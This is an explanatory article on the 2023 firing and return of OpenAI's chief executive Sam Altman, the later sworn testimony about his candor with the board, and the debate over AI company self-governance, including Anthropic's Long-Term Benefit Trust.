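# The trustworthiness of AI company leaders after OpenAI's 2023 board crisis

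## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had fired him gave up their seats. People still disagree about what Altman had done, and the dispute has grown into a broader argument about whether companies that build powerful AI can hold their leaders to account, and whether the character of those leaders affects how dangerous the technology becomes.

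### A charity in charge of a business

Altman, Elon Musk and several colleagues founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. It had no shareholders, and under its founding certificate no private person could profit from it. In its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, OpenAI described its goal as research for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

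The founders had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people do. They expected great benefits from it but also thought it carried catastrophic risk, which here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or lasting tyranny. OpenAI (2019) listed three dangers: machines that pursue goals their operators specified badly, malicious people who subvert working systems, and an economy that grows out of control without making anyone's life better. Its leaders also worried about a race in which developers would sacrifice safety work for speed. To avoid one, they said they were willing to merge with a like-minded organization, even if their investors got nothing. That would be hard for an ordinary company, whose directors answer to shareholders who can replace them, whereas a charity's directors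 owe their duty to its mission.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. According to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, its leaders estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion, so they created what they called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could own a share of it, but the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the charity. The charity's board controlled the company. Everyone who invested or took a job there signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and this was set out in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

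Microsoft accepted these terms. It invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, but got no seat on the nonprofit board.

Under the bylaws in the 2017 filing, directors could also remove one another quickly. Ordinary board business required either a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice by phone or email, or the written consent of every director. But the bylaws made the directors the charity's "members", a role that many organizations give to a separate group, and members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause, by written consent. This required no meeting or prior notice, only as many signatures as would have carried a vote with everyone present, which on a board of six meant four. After removing the other two directors, those four would be the whole board and could dismiss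 the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

Altman had pointed to this power as a reason to trust the company. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, in a remark that Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, recalled after the board had tried it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was praising the arrangement as late as November 10. At a conference in Paris he asked whether people would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta that opens The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. (The structure has changed since. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, in which the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26 percent stake and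 kept the right to appoint the directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

### The six directors

Venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, investor Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them. That left six directors, which the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called unusually few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

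Three of the six directors were co-founders who ran the company. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, who came from outside the company and held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies technology policy.

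Sutskever and the three outside directors acted against Altman. The outside directors needed Sutskever's support because they held only three of the board's six seats, short of a majority. Sutskever described the lead-up in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been talking with the outside directors about Altman's management, and at their request he sent them a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He did not send that memo to the full board. He also sent the outside directors a similar memo about Brockman.

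### Friday, November 17

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the four directors voted on Thursday, November 16, to fire Altman. He found out on a video call at about noon the next day, minutes before the firing took effect. Sutskever told Brockman on another call within half an hour, and the company published the announcement on its website soon afterwards.

OpenAI (2023) wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered "its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The directors no longer had confidence in him. For a chief executive, candor means telling the board what it needs to know to do its job, without waiting to be asked. A chief executive can fail to do that without saying anything false, so the charge might have covered anything from outright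 lies to a habit of leaving things out.

In their statement, the directors gave no example and named no subject, so a reader could not tell whether the trouble concerned safety, money or the way Altman treated people. Most of the statement was about the mission and about Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive while it looked for a permanent one. Sutskever testified two years later that the "deliberative" process had been "rushed", and he attributed this to the board's inexperience.

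Brockman was to lose his position as board chair but keep his job at the company, reporting to Murati. Within hours, he wrote to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

An anonymous investor told Fortune (2023) that the board had not informed investors before firing Altman. Executives at Microsoft, also an investor, reportedly had about a minute's notice. Investors could not vote the directors out, as shareholders of a normal company might have tried to do.

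### The weekend

By Saturday, several investors, including Microsoft, were reportedly pushing for Altman's return, and the board was discussing it. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but then let a deadline pass.

At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The executives also told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and that he thought she had put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely" no. Taken literally, Toner's point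 follows from OpenAI's structure, because the directors had a duty to the charity's purpose but none to keep the company alive. People whose jobs and savings were in the company took it quite differently, and the staff soon repeated the remark in their letter to the board.

The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about the idea, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon collapsed over what he called "practical obstacles". Sutskever remembered his colleagues as much keener on the merger than he was, and said Toner had suggested it. Toner replied in a public post that the Marketing AI Institute quoted, saying that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that she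 disagreed with his memory of the others' support. Sutskever was under oath and Toner was not, but his testimony alone does not settle the matter because he was recalling a hectic weekend two years later.

On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had installed two days earlier, was planning to rehire both men. Some of the messages she and Altman exchanged while he was out of office were made public as evidence in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) credited the exchange with inspiring many internet jokes.

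The talks broke down that evening. Instead of reinstating Altman, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days. Engadget's *Sam Altman will not be returning to OpenAI* noted that Sutskever had reportedly told the staff.

Emmett Shear, the new interim CEO, wrote that the process and communications around the firing had been "handled very badly", in a statement that appears in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to report on everything that had led up to it. He had also checked the board's reasons before taking the job. Fox Business' *What to know about OpenAI's new interim CEO Emmett Shear* quotes him rejecting a popular theory by writing that the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement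 on safety". He wrote that their reasoning was "completely different from that", but did not tell the public what it was.

### The letter

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new advanced AI research team there, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The new team gave OpenAI employees who wanted to follow Altman a place to go.

The same day, employees sent the board an open letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*: "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati against the company's interests, and they quoted back the remark that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". According to Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*, the signatories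 said they would quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, Altman and Brockman returned, and two new independent directors were appointed: Hurd, the former congressman, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive.

More than 500 people had signed the letter when InformationWeek published *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam* (2023). Another common count is 745. Both counts are about 97 percent of the company, and the signers included Murati.

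Sutskever also signed the letter, which demanded the resignation of the board he still sat on. Shortly before it came out, he had written in a post reproduced by OODA Loop, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. But D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes, and on Monday night they had not changed their position.

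### The deal

Early on Tuesday, November 21, a memo went out to staff about "intense discussions" to reunite the company. By the end of the day, there was an agreement that Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman would rejoin the company. Shear, who had to give up the chief executive job, posted that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after about 72 hours of work, as Fortune (2023) reported. Many accounts date the return to Wednesday, November 22, five days after the firing.

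Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor joined as chair, along with Lawrence Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. In return, Altman had to accept that neither he nor Brockman would regain his board seat, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale carried it out. In March 2024, OpenAI announced their finding that his behavior "did not mandate removal" and gave him a seat on the board again.

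Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella kept in close touch with Altman throughout and played a key role in both his reinstatement and the choice of new directors, according to trial coverage in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Microsoft also gained a nonvoting observer on the nonprofit board.

The three-person board was meant to be temporary. At the end of November, Taylor (2023) wrote that he would step away once the transitional work was finished and leave the oversight of OpenAI to his colleagues. He still chaired the board after the restructuring of October 2025, and D'Angelo and Altman were also members.

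## What "not consistently candid" meant, and the evidence for it

The board told the public that Altman was "not consistently candid" but gave no examples. Those came out later, mostly in a May 2024 interview with Helen Toner and in sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit. Some people who complained about Altman say he told them things that were false. Others say he withheld information from the board, told colleagues contradictory things, or obstructed the people who were supposed to supervise him. Each charge needs its own evidence, because one could be true while another is not.

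Candor matters more to a board than to most people who deal with a chief executive, because outside directors have other jobs and rely on him for much of what they know about the company. In video testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley said that when she joined the board in 2018 she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it would work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the same jury that a nonprofit's directors choose the chief executive and judge his work but do not run the organization, and that they should not accept one who fails to give them complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume their version of the facts, so his testimony concerns what a chief executive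 owes a board and is not evidence of what Altman did.

### False statements

The most specific allegation of a lie involves OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified under oath in a deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Murati was describing her own conversation with Altman, but whether his statement was false depends on what the legal department had told him, and she was not part of it. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* adds that she contacted Jason Kwon, the general counsel at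 the time, and made sure the model went through the review anyway.

Murati told this story before the trial. The memo that Ilya Sutskever sent the outside directors in 2023 has a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and a lawyer's questions about it in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* suggest that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever isn't a second witness, though, because he got the story and its screenshots from Murati and never spoke to Kwon. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought he knew at the time but realized in hindsight that he didn't.

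Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati by asking Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If this was the same model, that assumption conflicts with the report that Murati sent it through review. Sutskever did not know whether the review had taken place.

Toner made a related complaint from the board's side in May 2024. She said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that they therefore could not tell how well those processes were working. She was speaking from her own experience, but not under oath, and she gave no example.

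She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. Sutskever recalled that the paper, from October 2023, praised Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Sutskever had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. So Altman's grievance was real, but he could still have misled people in pursuing it. In March 2024 Altman publicly apologized for how he had handled a conflict with a former director, whom he did not name, but he did not say that he had lied.

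A dispute over departing employees' shares raised the same question for the whole staff. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been telling departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

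The signature proves that Altman approved the documents, but he may have signed them without reading them. In an April 2025 court filing in Musk's case, Todor Markov, a former employee who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew.

### Withheld information

Toner's best-known examples are about information the directors weren't given. She said they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested in other companies under OpenAI's name, even though he presented himself to them as having no financial interest in OpenAI.

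Another former director, Shivon Zilis, has since backed up the first claim under oath. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral. But OpenAI did not deny the claim. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project and that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why Altman didn't think the launch worth mentioning, but it also means that he was deciding what the board needed to know.

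OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the startup fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up control of the fund in 2024. He has said many times that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and at the trial he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither interest shows that he made decisions for the money, but the board could hardly apply OpenAI's limits on directors' financial stakes without knowing what each director owned.

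### Opposite things to different people

Murati testified that Altman worried her because he would tell one colleague something and then tell another "completely the opposite". She said he pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Asked whether she had found him candid and honest by the fall of 2023, she said, "Not always." (Reports disagree about one of her phrases. Khaleej Times has her saying that Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg has her saying it about Musk. Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018, before she joined the company, so Altman seems likelier.)

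Sutskever made the same accusation more bluntly on the first page of his memo, where he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that this was his view at the time and that he thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

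Accounts of the dossier's length vary, partly because there were two memos. The 52-page figure covers only the memo about Altman, which became Exhibit 19 in the lawsuit. Sutskever did not give a length for the memo about Brockman in his testimony.

The Altman memo relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever testified that "most or all" of its screenshots came from her, and he thought these included texts between Altman and Brockman. The memo also said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever got that claim from Murati, who told him about a conversation she had had with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he didn't check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said that its leaders didn't fire Altman but asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

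The memo listed other people the board might talk to, including the executive Bob McGrew and the researcher Nick Ryder. Sutskever recalled no discussion with the directors about contacting them. He hadn't spoken to them himself either. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and he now thinks secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

Sutskever did give an example from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The memo called this lying. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had seen it that way, his lawyer objected and he never answered. Another complaint was that Altman was indecisive. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman neither agreed nor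 refused. Sutskever thought these demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Such indecision is a failing in a manager, but it is quite different from lying. A boss who hates to disappoint people could also make contradictory promises without intending to deceive anyone.

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken with Altman many times and with more than a hundred people connected to him. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found many small incidents that added up, but no "smoking gun". Farrow said most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them.

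Some of the incidents were trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion ping-pong player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office (Altman said he had probably been joking). In a more serious account, he accused Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela of working against him and named another executive as his source. The executive came in and denied having said it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Marantz also described Altman publicly backing Anthropic in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of AI, while privately negotiating for the same contract.

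These stories came out through reporters, not a court, so nobody has cross-examined the people who told them. Altman told the reporters that he had been a people pleaser and had changed over time, and he defended some of his shifts as adapting to new circumstances. Farrow found this fairly sincere. He did not share the harshest critics' view of Altman as a Machiavellian schemer, but he thought Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment".

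### Resisting oversight

Toner testified by video that the directors had no single cause for firing Altman. They had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candor and "his resistance of board oversight", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley, also by video, described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She added that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty.

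Both women were under oath. They could speak first-hand about their own dealings with Altman, but McCauley's account of the culture came from other people. Much of the case that Altman resisted oversight also rests on the incidents already described, especially the board's lack of notice about ChatGPT and the alleged campaign against Toner. A chief executive may argue with his directors, and even ask the others to replace one of them. He is resisting oversight if he misleads them to get his way, so Toner's claim that he lied about her is especially important here.

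Sutskever's testimony on timing helps both sides. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" to him. This makes it hard to explain the firing as a sudden panic. It also means that Sutskever wanted Altman removed long before he collected the screenshots he used as evidence.

### Altman's defense

OpenAI's main answer is the inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that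 the board had fired him without a full inquiry or a chance to respond.

That is an important finding in Altman's favor, particularly against the theory that he had hidden a dangerous product from the board. But it does not clear him, because a board can have good reason to fire someone it is not obliged to fire, and the summary gave no finding on whether Altman had told the directors the truth. OpenAI published no full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the allegations. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but that he had been too removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

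Two of Altman's main accusers also wanted him back. Murati testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who had publicly regretted his part in the firing, testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company. This is good evidence that they thought firing him had become worse than keeping him. It is weaker evidence about whether he had been honest, since Murati still testified that he hadn't been, and Sutskever's stated reason was the company's survival.

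Both also have mixed interests. They now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, but Sutskever said his financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. If money influenced his testimony, it should have given him at least as much reason to favor Altman as to oppose him.

Altman said in court on May 12, 2026, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," and disagreed with the testimony that had portrayed him as dishonest. Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

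His defenders also have reason to be suspicious of Musk, who owns a rival AI business, xAI, now part of SpaceX. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undermine a competitor. Farrow and Marantz found that Altman's rivals, including intermediaries, some of them paid by Musk, were spreading damaging claims about his private life. They spent months investigating these claims and found no evidence for them. That is a good reason to distrust anonymous stories about Altman, but it doesn't discredit the Sutskever memo, which predates the lawsuit, and Musk did not choose what Murati had complained about in 2023.

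### The verdict of May 18, 2026

A nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and never reached the allegations themselves. They therefore did not decide whether Altman was honest. The judge said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding on timing. Even a ruling on the rest of the case might not have settled the board's complaint, because the trial, as The American Bazaar described it, focused on whether and when the defendants had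 made promises to Musk and broken them. Whether Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023 came in as evidence about his character.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026, no reliable source had reported that he had filed an appeal.

### How strong the evidence is

It is well established that several people who worked closely with Altman stopped trusting what he told them. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all said so under oath, in varying terms. Their accounts are not independent, because Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence and Sutskever passed it to Toner and McCauley. The claim that the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's launch is better supported than most, because two former directors made it and OpenAI's reply defended the launch without denying the claim.

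The claim about legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo still rests on Murati's word, and the claim that Altman lied to get Toner off the board rests mainly on Toner's. The safety board's records and Kwon's account of what he told Altman could together do much to settle the first claim, and the directors to whom Altman allegedly lied about Toner could help settle the second. WilmerHale may have asked Kwon and those directors, but OpenAI has not published what they said.

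## Whether an AI company can hold its own chief executive to account

In May 2024, six months after they lost their seats on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be left to govern themselves. Under self-governance, a company relies on its own board, charter and policies, instead of outside law, to restrain its conduct.

### The argument for regulation

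Toner and McCauley argued that OpenAI was unusually well equipped to restrain itself, because a charity controlled the business, but that this structure failed under the pressure of profit. They concluded that self-governance is unreliable and that governments must therefore regulate AI. They also stood by Altman's firing. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they saw later events, including his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, as a bad sign.

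Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers replied in The Economist within days. They rejected the two women's account and cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not prompted the firing. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation, so the two sides disagreed more about what had happened at OpenAI than about what governments should do.

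Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers's reply rebutted a safety charge the old board never made and did not address its actual complaint, which was about candor. He was right about that. The new directors' good experience with Altman is evidence that supervision was working better by May 2024, but it tells us little about how he treated the previous board, because a chief executive who has just survived a firing has strong reason to keep his next board well informed.

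Generalizing from OpenAI to every other company is harder to defend. The defeat of the best-protected board suggests that weaker boards should do worse only if OpenAI's board was well protected against the pressure that defeated it. Its structure stopped investors from voting the directors out but did not stop staff from leaving, and employees' shares gave them a reason to fear any upheaval. Ordinary companies, with no charity in charge, dismiss chief executives fairly often, and most of those dismissals are not reversed.

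Still, one failure of self-governance under fairly favorable conditions is a serious warning when a technology may carry catastrophic risk, so Toner and McCauley did not need to show that self-governance always fails. Their conclusion also assumes that governments would do better. A regulator can force a company to hand over documents, and employees can't get rid of it by threatening to resign. But companies can lobby it, and it may know less than a good board does. Most AI rules also wouldn't settle whether a chief executive had been candid with his directors, although rules on safety testing could make his candor matter less.

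### Why the firing did not hold

Under OpenAI's bylaws, four directors' signatures were enough to remove Altman. To make the removal last, the directors also needed support that the bylaws could not guarantee, from employees willing to work for his successor, investors willing to keep funding the company, and Microsoft, which supplied its computing power.

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale would have turned their shares into cash, while the company's collapse could have made them nearly worthless. Employees had agreed to put the mission ahead of their shares, but doing so is harder just before a payout than on joining a company.

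The employees' letter said Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs, so they could threaten to resign without much fear of unemployment. But resigning would have wrecked the share sale, so they stood to gain most if the board gave in. Money was surely not their only motive. They also liked their colleagues, believed in their work and resented the board's refusal to explain itself, and the number of signatures doesn't measure any one of these motives.

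Investors could lose their stakes, and they could press the directors in private. Microsoft had more at risk than most, with a multibillion-dollar investment and products built on OpenAI's models. It would keep its partner if Altman returned, but it also had a better fallback than anyone else, because it stood to hire him and much of his workforce if he didn't. The directors faced the prospect of a charity controlling a company with almost no staff.

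Some of the people who helped bring Altman back did so because they feared OpenAI would collapse, rather than because they trusted his honesty. Sutskever signed the letter for that reason, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety and policy at OpenAI, gave a similar reason for supporting Altman's return. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same report includes a less flattering account from Toner, who said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing, without realizing that she was the one who decided it.

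Three people can't speak for more than 700, but their accounts are a good reason not to read the letter as a vote of confidence in Altman's candor. The directors gave way to the same fear. Marcus took their willingness to step down as proof that they wanted OpenAI to survive, even though Toner had said its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Their willingness to step down also meant that anyone who could credibly threaten to destroy the company could overrule its board.

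### Whether better preparation would have saved the decision

Another explanation is that the directors handled the firing badly. They surprised Microsoft, relied on a memo with unchecked secondhand stories, and appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision. Above all, as Fortune (2023) noted on the day of Altman's return, they had never given the public a clear reason for it.

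Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors meant well but were wrong to fire Altman. He added that even if they had been right, they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation. Toner offered a short one only after stepping down, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and not about slowing its work.

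The directors had a reason for secrecy before the firing, since Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to stop them. That reason disappeared once they announced it. They may have stayed silent afterward to protect Murati as a source or because they worried about lawsuits, but they were still asking employees to risk their savings over a complaint they would not describe.

A detailed account that Murati had publicly backed might well have split the staff. The board lost partly through its own mistakes, which weakens the op-ed's second premise. But outsiders still shouldn't rely on self-governance as a safeguard if part-time directors can remove a popular chief executive only by making almost no mistakes against people with far more money.

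### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried a different design. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said it thought this wasn't enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. So it created a special class of stock and gave it to a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company.

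The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust use the trust's stock to choose directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which they would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. They also get advance notice of certain major actions. Anthropic wanted the trustees for extreme situations, for instance to make sure that its leaders test a new model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect them to interfere in daily business.

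Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who elect their successors. The company called the Trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. According to a Harvard law paper reported on by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's but has not solved the tension between mission and investors.

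Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, Anthropic confirmed that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. That majority is four of seven, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so the public can't outvote the founders when they agree. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share lapses only after the number of founders in that company has stayed below three for 90 days.

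The Trust can't directly fire Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It would have to choose directors willing to fire him, and all four of its directors might have to vote together, because the founders control the other three seats. Amodei holds one of those seats, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, holds another.

A single vacancy can erase that margin. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, described the company's charter in October. At that point, one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors on each side. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which a vote on his own job would presumably create.

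Another rule applies to one designated seat among the Trust's four. If the trustees choose a director for that seat, or remove that director without cause, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the committee and the employees both opposed the trustees, the Trust would be sure of only three of the seven board seats. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

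Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thought the Trust looked more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research center. The four in office in October 2026 were a global health executive, a former Federal Reserve chairman, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. They may be very good at judging whether a chief executive is being honest with them, but they would probably need outside help to judge a technical safety claim.

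Anthropic has in effect given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff seized in 2023. A vote under agreed rules would be more orderly than a threat to leave, although employees could do both. Suppliers also have power over the company. Zinner put its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Some suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, although Zinner cautioned that this does not show they have used those rights to apply pressure. The company would still have to pay its bills if directors delayed a profitable model or dismissed the person championing it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would remain after the company missed a revenue target.

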